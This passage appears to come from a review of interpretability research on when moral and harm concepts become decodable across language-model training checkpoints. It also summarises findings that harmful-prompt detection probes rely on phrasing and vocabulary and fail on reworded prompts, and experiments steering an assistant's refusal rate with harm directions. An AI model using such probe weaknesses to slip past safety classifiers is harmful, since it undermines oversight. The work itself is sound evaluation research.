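The onsets suggest that a model learns moral vocabulary first, then sentiment, then compositional moral meaning, then syntax. The lexical floors decrease in the same order, so the easier a dataset is to sort by vocabulary alone, the earlier its probe reaches 70 per cent.

The baseline used no language model. It was a simple classifier fitted to the word counts of each sentence, with rarer words given more weight. Both sentences of each pair went into the same part of the data, so the classifier couldn't learn a sentence frame from one and use it on the other. It reached 86 per cent on the single-word pairs.

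This makes the first onset look much less impressive. At step 1,000 the probe for single moral words scored 76 per cent, which is worse than the word counts, so the model's activations still carried less usable information than a list of the words in the sentence. The sentiment probe was also just below its floor at onset. When they crossed the 70 per cent threshold, only the compositional and syntax probes were above their floors, by 8 and 13 points. Crossing that threshold therefore means something different for each probe.

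The syntax row is another reason for caution. In the crosscoder study of subject-verb agreement, Pythia-1B preferred the correct verb form more than 90 per cent of the time by about step 2,000. OLMo-2 1B is similar in size and processes the same amount of text per step, so it's unlikely to have needed until step 6,000 to learn basic grammar. A linear probe on averaged activations is more probably a poor way to detect whether a sentence is well formed. The compositional probe uses the same averaging, so it could also be late in detecting what the model has learned.

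The author accepts that onset timing can't separate compositional encoding from lexical difficulty, and rests the case on a different test.

### Transfer to an unseen construction

The test trains a probe on three of the four constructions and evaluates it on the fourth. For example, a probe might learn from the motive, target and consequence pairs, then label sentences about a judge who frees an innocent or a guilty prisoner. Repeating this with each construction held out gives four scores to average. The constructions share few of the words that distinguish the two sentences in a pair, though "protect" appears in two constructions.

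On the finished model, the probe averaged 84.8 per cent on constructions it had not been trained on, with scores between 80 and 91 per cent for the four constructions. The word-count classifier scored 59.8 per cent on the same task. On the role-reversal pairs, where word counts were least useful, the probe scored 81 per cent. On new pairs from constructions it had already seen, it scored 85.8 per cent, only one percentage point higher than its average on unseen constructions.

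This is the study's best evidence for the second of the four claims, that the model encodes moral value in context. It is less decisive than the 25-point gap suggests, because a word-count classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated words. A language model gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, so a probe that learned to associate "humiliate" with the worse sentence might do the same for "hurt", without any information about how the words combine. A stricter baseline would run the same transfer test on the model's initial word vectors, before attention has moved information between positions.

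The target pairs count against the simpler explanation that the probe had learned only that pleasant words go with good acts. Giving bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, but "hungry" is a more negative word than "wealthy". The same goes for offering a coat to a "shivering child" rather than a "bored heir". A probe that relied on pleasant words should get such pairs backwards, yet no construction fell below 80 per cent. However, for the lexical floors, the author counted a classifier that got 40 per cent right as if it had got 60 per cent right, since a reversed signal is still a signal. If the transfer scores follow the same rule, a probe that got the target pairs backwards could also score highly, and the pairs would no longer count against the simpler explanation.

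Transfer also gives a better date than the onset table. The author ran the test at all 37 checkpoints:

| Step | Tokens | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 67% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | above 70% |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 78% |
| 9,000 | 19 billion | about 82% |
| 36,000 | 76 billion | 83% |
| Finished model | about 4 trillion | 85% |

By step 2,000 the probe outperformed word counts. On this measure, compositional moral encoding begins one or two checkpoints after the single-word onset, and most of the 4,000-step lag in the onset table disappears. The table probably shows a longer lag because its onset figures average over all 16 layers, while compositional information is concentrated in the middle layers, 8 to 10. The weaker layers at either end lower the average, which makes the onset appear later.

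Accuracy on single moral words levelled off at about step 4,000. As the linguistic results would suggest, accuracy on the harder transfer test kept improving for longer, but only until about step 9,000, roughly 10 billion tokens later. After that, it gained only about three more points by the end of training, when the model had processed about 200 times as much text as at step 9,000.

### Measuring robustness with noise

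Once a probe is right 95 per cent of the time, accuracy has little room to show further change. The study's second method asks instead how much random noise the probe can tolerate. Reblitz-Richardson describes the procedure. The researcher fits a probe to clean activations, adds noise to the held-out ones, and finds the level at which the probe fails:

σ* = the smallest σ for which accuracy on h + ε falls below 60 per cent

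Here ε is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The study tried σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and averaged accuracy over ten draws of noise at each level. σ* is called a layer's critical noise, and a layer with a low σ* is fragile.

The invented probe from the betrayal example had w = (2, −1) and gave the betrayal a score of 0.8 and the greeting −0.6. Adding noise of size σ to each entry of the activation changes a score with standard deviation σ × ‖w‖, or about 2.24σ. At σ = 0.1 that is 0.22, and the probe almost never gets either sentence wrong. Its expected accuracy falls to 85 per cent at σ = 0.3, 62 per cent at σ = 1 and 54 per cent at σ = 3, so σ* is 3.

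If another layer holds the same two activations multiplied by ten, the sentences are just as easy to tell apart, but it takes ten times as much noise to confuse them, so σ* is 30. σ* therefore depends on the overall size of the activations as well as on how well they separate the sentences.

The study found this confound in its own first results, which measured noise in raw units. The single-word probe's critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 while accuracy stayed near 95 per cent, which seemed to show a change in the representation that accuracy couldn't detect. Late layers also tolerated far more noise than early ones, but their activation entries are typically about eight times as large. The author therefore divided each layer's activations by their root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) at each checkpoint, refitted the probes and repeated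 the test.

| Comparison | Raw units | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Single moral words, step 4,000 to step 36,000 | 18.3 to 4.7 | 13.8 to 15.0 |
| Compositional moral, levelling-off to step 36,000 | 6.6 to 1.8 | 4.1 to 5.9 |
| Late layers relative to early layers | up to 14.7 times | 1.8 to 3.1 times |

After rescaling, the fall in robustness disappears, and so does most of the difference between layers. The paper does not treat the remaining factor of two as a real difference in robustness, because layers also differ in how their activations are spread across directions, and uniform noise affects some of these distributions more than others.

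Before the correction, the author had decided to accept the compositional probe's decline only if critical noise fell by at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000, and by more than the spread across four data splits. Critical noise fell from 4.65 to 2.46, easily meeting both conditions. But all four splits used activations of the same size, so repeating the test across them could not have exposed the problem.

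The author concludes that raw critical noise is still safe for comparisons within one layer, including comparisons of the same layer at different checkpoints. The claim about checkpoints is doubtful, because rescaling also removed the trend over training, which implies that activation size changes between checkpoints as well as between layers. In the later paper, Reblitz-Richardson found a similar problem when comparing an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Moral probes on the mixture-of-experts model seemed about 2.3 times as fragile, but the rescaled test indicated that this difference was also due to activation size.

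The noise measure therefore provides little evidence of change in moral concepts during pretraining after accuracy levels off. The compositional probe's rescaled value does rise from 4.1 to 5.9, but the author treats it as flat.

### Fine-tuning on stories, rules and Darwin

One robustness result survives the correction in weaker form. The author took the model at step 1,000, when moral words had only just become readable, and trained it further on three small collections of text:

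- **Narrative:** 247,000 tokens of tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen.
- **Declarative:** 500,000 tokens of sentences built from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong".
- **Non-moral:** 420,000 tokens of Darwin.

Training used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and processed about 2 million tokens, so the model saw the tales about eight times and the template sentences about four times. Ordinary pretraining covers a thousand times as much text in the same number of steps.

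The single-word probe ended at 74 per cent for the tales and 75 per cent for the other two, so moral text gave no advantage over Darwin. This suggests that a small amount of explicitly moral text can't speed up progress on even the easiest moral probe, but it is little evidence about pretraining, where models see far more of such text.

Robustness differed more. In raw units, critical noise was 7.4 after training on the tales, 6.9 after Darwin and 5.6 after the templates. Activations in the template-trained model were about 10 per cent smaller on average, so the author repeated the comparison with a formula that computes critical noise from the probe's margins and corrects for activation size. The template model was still the most fragile, at 1.37 compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two natural texts, but the correction removed about two thirds of the gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval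 for the difference between tales and templates ran from 0.01 to 0.91, barely excluding zero.

The author attributes the probe's fragility to the model memorising the templates. The model's prediction error fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the templates but from 4.3 to 4.0 on the tales, and memorised patterns may separate moral from neutral sentences by only a narrow margin. This is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish the effect of moral rules from that of repetitive text. A fourth collection, made up of non-moral templates such as "Copper is a metal", would separate the two. If it made the moral probe just as fragile, the moral content of the sentences would be irrelevant to the effect.

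### The plateau at 77 per cent

The compositional and syntax probes both level off at 77 per cent, about 20 points below the other two probes. Either a model with one billion parameters encodes these properties only weakly, or the probes can't extract them.

The probe may be partly responsible for the low accuracy. It averages the activations of all tokens in a sentence, which discards their order and dilutes information concentrated at one position. In the sentence about the man with the loaf, the verdict may be clearest at "stranger", after the model has processed the adjective, but the average mixes that activation with those of "he" and "the". Qian and colleagues avoided this by using the last token, though their labels and model were too different for a direct comparison. Averaging over layers lowers the figure further, since the best single layer of the finished model reached 86 per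 cent on the compositional pairs.

A proposed follow-up is to run the same probes on larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. If compositional accuracy rises with size and syntax accuracy stays at 77 per cent, the small model was the bottleneck. If neither changes, the bottleneck was probably the probe. Keeping the same model and changing the probe would take less compute. The new probe could use the last token or let a classifier weight the positions.

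The staged result also rests on one model trained mainly on English and tested only in English. The test sets are small enough for individual sentences to matter. An early version of the moral pairs gave unstable results for liberty until the author removed neutral sentences that accidentally had moral content. Because each of the six moral foundations had only 16 test sentences, the author draws no conclusion about their order. The author did not run three standard checks on the single-word probe: holding out all pairs that contain a given word, paraphrasing the test sentences, and breaking the link between surface features and labels.

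## Testing whether probes detect morality or vocabulary

In a 2026 report on 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that a linear direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even in an untrained network, for seven kinds of harm. A network with random weights has no concept of harm, so if separation is already near its maximum before training, tracking it across checkpoints can't show when the concept emerges. Maruyama and Pace designed most of their further tests to find out what the direction was responding to.

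Their checkpoints run from step 0 through pretraining and post-training to the finished assistant. They are 1,000 steps apart up to step 9,000, then 10,000 apart, then 100,000 apart. According to Reblitz-Richardson, the main stage of pretraining has about 1.41 million steps, which works out to about 4.2 million tokens per step, twice as many as in Pythia.

The harmful prompts come from BeaverTails, a safety dataset sorted by type of harm. Maruyama and Pace used its seven largest categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each supplied 1,000 prompts for building a direction and about 150 for testing it. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. At each checkpoint, the direction for a category is the difference between two average activations at layer 15:

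d = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

They built a general harm direction in the same way from an equal mix of the categories. A prompt's score is h·d, and they measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 5 and 2 and two harmless ones score 3 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Layer 15 was the best layer in the finished assistant, so early checkpoints may be at a disadvantage if their best layer was different.

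Even so, AUROC was around 0.9 at the start of training. This is probably because each word has a fixed random vector, which also lets linguistic probes score well on untrained networks. If "steal" is common in the harmful prompts and rare in Alpaca, the average for harmful prompts shifts towards the vector for "steal", and any new prompt containing the word scores higher. A question mark or an opening such as "How do I" can have the same effect.

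Probes have also scored well on untrained models in other studies. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on untrained Pythia models scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three number tasks, probably by learning a value for each number's token. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialized model detected sentiment in film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with a randomized one of the same design, because a result can be well above chance and still no better than the randomized network's.

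### Control tasks

A probe might also succeed by memorising a label for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily part-of-speech probes can do this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. ELMo could not have learned these random tags in training, so the probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

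selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

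The real-task accuracies are within a point of each other. A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on untrained layers, but it is nearly 11 points more selective, so it depends less on recognising individual words. The small neural network can memorise almost any set of labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

Selectivity is less informative for moral concepts, because high selectivity rules out memorising but not vocabulary detection. Suppose a control task gives "betrayed", "greeted" and the other contrasting words random labels, and 40 per cent of the test sentences contain a contrasting word that the probe saw during fitting. The probe's expected accuracy on the control task can't exceed 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 per cent. A probe that gets 96 per cent of the real labels right then has a selectivity of at least 26 points, even if it only detects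 loaded words. It would be able to label "deceived" correctly after seeing only "betrayed", because the two words have similar vectors.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike any natural language task, because their ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked through prompts scored 74 per cent on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

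Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes with random labels designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives one random label to each position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone could predict the outcome it studies. A control for moral probes could give one random label to each sentence frame.

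As a simpler control, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and rebuilt the general direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.512, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the spread between runs grew later in training, and single runs could score very high or very low, so one shuffled run is a poor control. A small imbalance between the shuffled groups can cause these extreme scores. If one group is 52 per cent harmful and the other 48 per cent, the difference between their averages is 0.04 times the true harm direction, plus noise. AUROC ignores the length of a direction, so even this small difference can be enough for a high score once training has made the two kinds of prompt form tight clusters.

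### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work for its accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The better the activations predict the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides refit the probe after each block and use it to compress the next one:

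L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

Here K is the number of possible labels and t₁ is the size of the first block, which the sender must send uncompressed. If the probe gives a label probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits.

An example with invented probabilities uses 16 sentences, labelled moral or neutral, in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 16 bits.

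| | First 4 labels | Next 4 | Last 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: probability of the correct label | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | |
| Model A: cost in bits | 4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Model B: probability of the correct label | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | |
| Model B: cost in bits | 4 | 4 | 5.9 | 13.9 |

With enough training sentences, probes on both models might reach 95 per cent accuracy. The probe on model A would still have a shorter description length, because it learns the pattern after a few examples.

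In ELMo's initial word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 per cent). But the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the tags using the probe, was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. In eight of ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random task or failed to separate the two tasks properly, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Description length is also usually shorter for trained networks than for randomly initialized ones, but for coreference, ELMo's second layer needed 56.8 kilobits and the random network 54.3.

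This measure suits checkpoint studies. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each checkpoint's description length by that of the same model at step 0, so each point on the curve is relative to the untrained baseline. For grammar and word meaning, the ratio improved over the same steps as the probe scores. The moral checkpoint studies described so far used accuracy, noise tolerance or AUROC instead.

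A short description length doesn't prove that a probe has found a moral concept. The rule "harmful if it contains a weapon word" is also simple and compresses the labels very well. Control tasks and description length both reveal when a probe has memorised arbitrary labels, but it is harder to tell when a probe has learned a real pattern in vocabulary instead of morality.

### Probes that fail on new prompts

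*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found such regularities in probes meant to detect malicious prompts. The probes scored above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the datasets used to fit them. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, mostly scoring above 95 per cent.

The probes were much less accurate on new datasets. One probe, fitted to BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell from 99.5 per cent accuracy to 29 per cent on HarmBench. All the HarmBench prompts are harmful, so the probe classified 71 per cent of them as benign. Probes on base models also lost accuracy.

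To identify the cue that probes use, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on Alpaca and the harmful set AdvBench classified only 20.6 per cent of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer had the form of the originals, accuracy rose to 96 per cent. Both versions were harmless in meaning, so the probe must have relied heavily on phrasing. Single words also mattered, since the false alarm rate was 40 to 80 per cent on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

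Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right at least 96.5 per cent of the time, so the failure lay in the probes.

Accuracy can also overstate the failure. Suppose a probe gives ordinary instructions a score of 0, cleaned prompts 2 and harmful prompts 3. With the boundary halfway between ordinary and harmful prompts, at 1.5, the probe classifies every cleaned prompt as harmful. But harmful prompts always score higher than cleaned ones, so the AUROC for that comparison is 1. The probe responds mostly to form (2 points) but also to content (1 point), and comparing harmful prompts with cleaned ones isolates the response to content.

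### Rewording and matching the prompts

Maruyama and Pace ran that comparison across training, using the datasets of Wang and colleagues. They also had a language model reword the BeaverTails and Alpaca test prompts, with instructions to keep each prompt's meaning but avoid the vocabulary of the original prompts and the training set.

| Test prompts | Differences between the two sides | AUROC early in training |
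|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails and Alpaca | meaning, vocabulary, form | around 0.9 at step 0 |
| The same prompts, reworded | meaning, new vocabulary, some of the form | 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories; near the ceiling for violence and privacy |
| Harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | meaning, vocabulary, form | high at some checkpoints, with irregular jumps |
| Harmful prompts and their cleaned versions | meaning and the few words that carry it | near 0.5 at step 0, then a mostly steady rise |
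| Harmful prompts and paraphrases of the cleaned versions | meaning, vocabulary, form | high at some checkpoints again |

Rewording removed only part of the shortcut. One reason may be that the instructions required the language model to keep the harmful prompts at the same average length and with the same punctuation as the training set. If BeaverTails has more question marks than Alpaca, the reworded prompts would keep that difference. Using prompts from other datasets didn't solve the problem either, since any harmful and harmless collections can differ in format.

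Only the matched pairs produced the curve expected of something learned. Each harmful prompt has the same form as its cleaned version, so form can't help a probe tell them apart. Paraphrasing only the harmless prompts brought the early signal back, which confirms that the probes had partly relied on sentence structure.

The matched pairs still differ in loaded words such as "bomb". At step 0, the vector for "bomb" is unrelated to those of other weapons. Once training has brought those vectors closer together, a direction built from BeaverTails can separate "bomb" from "bread" by vocabulary alone. The rising curve is therefore good evidence that something about harm becomes decodable through training, but not that the model encodes morality compositionally. The transfer test on OLMo-2 1B is better evidence of compositional encoding. Maruyama and Pace also set no onset threshold for the matched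 curve, so it shows that decodability rises but not the training step at which it begins.

### Categories that change together

The seven categories had nearly identical AUROC curves on the original prompts. Because all the curves were near the ceiling from the start, they provide little evidence about whether the model learns the categories in a particular order. Other measures also moved together. When the average activation for one category shifted sharply between checkpoints, so did the averages for the other categories and for the harmless prompts. Much of the change was therefore a general shift in the activation space, not one specific to harm.

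Maruyama and Pace measured the angles between the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply until about step 1,000 (4 billion tokens) and then stayed fairly level. Violence and non-violent crime remained close to general harm, discrimination was further away, and privacy was the clearest outlier. *Harmfulness Score vs Deviation*, the report's companion web page, plots how far each category lies along the general harm direction and how far to the side of it.

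Maruyama and Pace conclude that the model has a shared harm component plus structure specific to each category. Some of the similarity between categories comes from how the directions are calculated. If the average activations for violence, privacy and harmless prompts were equally long and all at right angles, they would have nothing in common, but subtracting the harmless average from the other two would still give the violence and privacy directions a cosine similarity of 0.5. The general direction is also calculated using prompts from every category, which makes it more similar to each category's direction. Since the categories were already partly grouped at step 0, some of the grouping must come from the wording of the prompts.

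The directions kept rotating during training, though the angles between them barely changed. Directions from step 1,000 or 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but worked less well in post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both, and directions from post-trained models worked on pretraining checkpoints back to about that step. The largest single rotation occurred during supervised fine-tuning. These comparisons used the original prompts, so vocabulary may account for part of the transfer.

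### Steering the finished model

Maruyama and Pace also added directions from six checkpoints to the finished assistant's activations and had a language model count refusals. With no direction added, the assistant refused about 31 per cent of the test questions, half of which were harmful and half harmless.

Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the output incoherent, and scaling them to the size of the assistant's activations didn't control refusals reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards, added in small amounts, changed the refusal rate predictably and left most answers coherent. By that step the model had processed about 420 billion tokens, which is 7 per cent of the main stage and more than five times as much text as OLMo-2 1B had processed at its last early checkpoint. Only six checkpoints cover the whole of training, so the change could have come well before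 step 100,000.

Pushing towards harm sometimes raised the refusal rate close to 100 per cent, so the assistant refused harmless questions too. Pushing away from harm lowered the rate only modestly. Directions from post-trained models were much more powerful, and adding small amounts of them caused large increases in refusals.

This is evidence for the third claim, that the concept affects behaviour, but only in the finished assistant. A direction from an early checkpoint could fail to affect the assistant because the activation space has rotated since then, even if it affected behaviour in the checkpoint it came from. Testing this would require steering each checkpoint with its own direction and measuring a base-model behaviour, such as how the model continues a story about a theft. Refusal is also an imperfect proxy for harm. Maruyama and Pace cite work showing that models represent the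 two separately. Adding a truthfulness direction of the same length would show whether the extra refusals are specific to the harm direction.

### A checklist for onset claims

A claim that a moral concept appears at a particular step should pass five checks.

1. Compare with an untrained model. Fit the same probe to the same network with random weights, ideally several times, and measure the rise from that score instead of from 50 per cent. The original harm curves fail this check and the matched ones pass.

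2. Compare with words alone. An onset should count only once the probe beats a classifier that sees just the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of benchmark contamination, sets a high standard by requiring the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences, together with a random-label control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives its word-based classifier the same data splits as the probe, which keeps the comparison fair. The single-word moral probe on OLMo-2 1B was still below its lexical floor at its reported onset.

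3. Test on new wording, and change both classes in the same way. Otherwise the rewriting can add a new cue, as it did when only the harmless prompts were paraphrases.

4. Train several models from different seeds. Like the OLMo-2 1B study, the harm report followed a single training run. The harm curves on reworded prompts jumped around steps 80,000 and 200,000, and a second run would show whether those jumps recur. PolyPythias makes such repeats possible for small models. Test sets need to be large enough as well. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent.

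5. Run the same test on something that isn't moral. If a non-moral contrast of similar difficulty appears at the same step, the timing reflects a general change in the model. Maruyama and Pace tried this with true and false statements about cities, and AUROC for truthfulness started lower than for harm and rose during pretraining. They suspect that the truthfulness data simply contain fewer shortcuts. A fair comparison needs a battery of non-moral contrasts matched to the moral ones in sentence form, word frequency and lexical floor.

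## Whether harm, fairness, loyalty and consent appear in a fixed order

On OLMo-2 1B, probes for all six moral foundations reach a perfect score by step 3,000, after about 6.3 billion tokens. Some reach it a checkpoint or two before others, but the test sets are too small to show that harm, fairness and loyalty appear at different times.

### Six foundations by step 3,000

Reblitz-Richardson divided the 240 single-word moral pairs by foundation and fitted a separate probe for each foundation at the same 37 checkpoints. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

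| Foundation | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | First perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority/subversion | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% | step 1,000 |
| Care/harm | 69% | 88% | 100% | 94% | step 2,000 |
| Fairness/cheating | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | step 2,000 |
| Sanctity/degradation | 69% | 75% | 94% | 100% | step 3,000 |
| Loyalty/betrayal | 63% | 63% | 94% | 100% | step 3,000 |
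| Liberty/oppression | 69% | 94% | 88% | 100% | step 3,000 |

Each figure comes from 16 test sentences, so one sentence changes it by about six percentage points. At step 1,000, authority leads care by two sentences. The largest gap is six sentences, between authority and loyalty. If two foundations were equally easy to read from the model, a gap that large would appear in about 2 per cent of comparisons, but there are 15 pairs to compare, which raises the chance of finding at least one. The author treats the whole order as sampling noise.

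Picking the best of 16 layers also inflates the scores. A classifier that guesses will get at least 11 of 16 sentences right about one time in ten, so a best score of 69 per cent on the untrained network is unsurprising.

The order also depends on how accurate the probe has to be. If it has to be perfect, liberty is in the last group. At a threshold of 90 per cent, liberty and authority both reach it at step 1,000 and the other four at step 2,000. At the 70 per cent threshold that the same study used for its main onsets, fairness reaches it before training begins and only loyalty takes until step 2,000. The choice of sentences also affects the order, as the unstable early results for liberty showed.

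These data can't show whether word frequency makes harm appear before fairness, because this could happen before step 1,000. A better test would use Pythia's early checkpoints and more sentences. The author's full set of 1,200 pairs has 400 sentences per foundation, which would cut the standard error on an accuracy of 80 per cent from 10 percentage points to 2.

### Comparing the directions

The later paper by Reblitz-Richardson, on how models organise moral knowledge, asks how the six foundations relate to each other. It takes the fitted vector w from each foundation's probe and compares the vectors by cosine similarity:

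cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm probe has w = (2, −1) and the fairness probe has w = (1, 1). Then u·v is 2 − 1 = 1, the lengths are 2.24 and 1.41, and the cosine is 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. The paper distinguishes three outcomes for the average over all 15 pairs of foundations:

- **Collapse:** the cosines are close to 1. The model marks text as moral but doesn't separate the foundations.
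- **Isolation:** the cosines are close to 0. Each foundation has its own direction and they have nothing in common.
- **Integration:** the cosines lie in between. The foundations share something, but each also has a part of its own.

The paper counts a wide range of values as integration, since it applies the term "collapse" only above 0.95 and calls 0.8 to 0.95 an intermediate zone. Its definition of integration also requires the angles to reflect known relationships from moral psychology, and this condition was harder to meet.

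Each probe fits 2,049 parameters to only 32 pairs of sentences, so its direction could easily be unreliable. To check this, the author refitted every probe 200 times on resampled pairs. In layers 6 to 15 of the finished model, the refitted directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the originals, with one marginal exception. The figures below are averages over those layers.

| Step | Tokens | Mean cosine | Mean accuracy |
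|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 76 billion | 0.29 | 96–98% |

In the finished model, the mean cosine between the foundations' directions is about 0.26. If each direction consists of one part shared by all the foundations and a private part at right angles to everything else, the shared part accounts for about a quarter of the squared length. OLMo-2 7B and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters gave similar values.

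The author concludes that the layout of the foundations forms first and that the model then slowly separates them. The evidence for the first claim is that the cosine rises slightly earlier than accuracy. It is near its peak at step 2,000, when accuracy is still to rise by ten points, but both have stopped rising by step 5,000. Some of the cosine's rise is probably also an artefact. A poor probe's direction is mostly noise, and random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost at right angles. As the probes improve, the measured cosine will therefore rise even if the relationship between the concepts stays the same.

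The later decline, from 0.34 to 0.29, is more interesting because accuracy is flat by then. But an earlier run, in which the author had not fixed the probes' random seed, produced spurious jumps between about 0.28 and 0.38. Fixing the seed removed them. The jumps were twice as large as the decline, so the decline would be more convincing if it appeared under several seeds.

The study's other two measures do not establish an order among the foundations. The six directions span five dimensions at every checkpoint, but five is the most the method allows, and six random directions also span five. The foundations' noise tolerances overlap too much to put any of them first or last.

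### What the shared part could be

The six moral directions might resemble each other only because each separates loaded sentences from neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with six non-moral probes, for sentiment, register (the style of the text), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These probes used the same number of pairs, each with its own matched neutral sentence. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.013, compared with about 0.26 for the moral probes. All six reached perfect accuracy, so the low similarity wasn't because the probes failed to detect their concepts.

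Matched neutral sentences are essential. When the six non-moral contrasts all used a single set of 40 neutral sentences, the mean cosine rose to 0.53. Maruyama and Pace's harm categories also shared a single pool of harmless prompts, and their scores moved together through training.

The matched result is good evidence that the moral cosine isn't a by-product of the method. It is weaker evidence that what the concepts share is specifically moral, because tense and topic are unrelated, while harm, betrayal and oppression are all kinds of wrongdoing. Six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of illness, might well have a positive cosine too. The author also ran this comparison only on the finished model, so it can't show when in training the shared part appeared.

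The author also suggests that the shared part could be emotional charge, which remains untested. "She betrayed the woman" describes a wrong, but it is also more upsetting than "She greeted the woman". A control could use pairs such as "The flood ruined the house" and "The flood reached the house", which differ in emotional charge but involve no wrongdoing. If several such contrasts aligned with the moral directions, there would be little reason to call the shared part moral.

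What the moral foundations share could also be evaluation in general. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from better and worse versions of moral conduct, and another from pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 across 14 models. Adding the non-moral direction to the activations also raised the models' ratings of moral phrases. These results make a purely moral component less likely, but they don't settle what the foundations share, because the directions separate good from bad, not moral from neutral.

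*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some large models conflate different kinds of good. Its test sentences, which vary moral quality and grammatical errors independently, could help test probes for moral value. Human raters scored one ungrammatical sentence about sheltering refugees high on morality and low on grammar. A probe for moral value should track the morality score regardless of the grammar score.

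### No sign of the two groups

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the model reflects the theory's division into individualizing and binding groups, counting liberty as individualizing. If it did, cosine similarities should be higher within the groups than between them. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, they average 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between groups.

The significance test could not have confirmed the theory's two groups, because there are only 10 ways to split six foundations into two groups of three. The test compares the theory's split with all the others, so even if the theory's split ranked first, the p-value would be 1/10, above the usual limit of 0.05. With a seventh foundation, the test could have reached significance, because there are 35 ways to split seven foundations into groups of three and four, which gives a minimum p-value of about 0.03.

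The author therefore reports a lack of evidence for the groups rather than evidence against them. Still, the theory's split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten at any layer, and the differences were always close to zero, so any effect of the two groups on this model's directions is small.

The paper gives more attention to the pairing of care and sanctity, which fall in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But in all three of the paper's printed similarity tables, care and sanctity are less alike than the average pair (0.229 against 0.262 at layer 7). Clustering can group two directions just because neither fits well elsewhere. The strongest similarities at the last layer are between authority and loyalty (0.415) and between authority and liberty (0.393). The similarity between authority and liberty makes sense if the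 model represents who has power over whom, since disobedience and oppression both involve that relationship.

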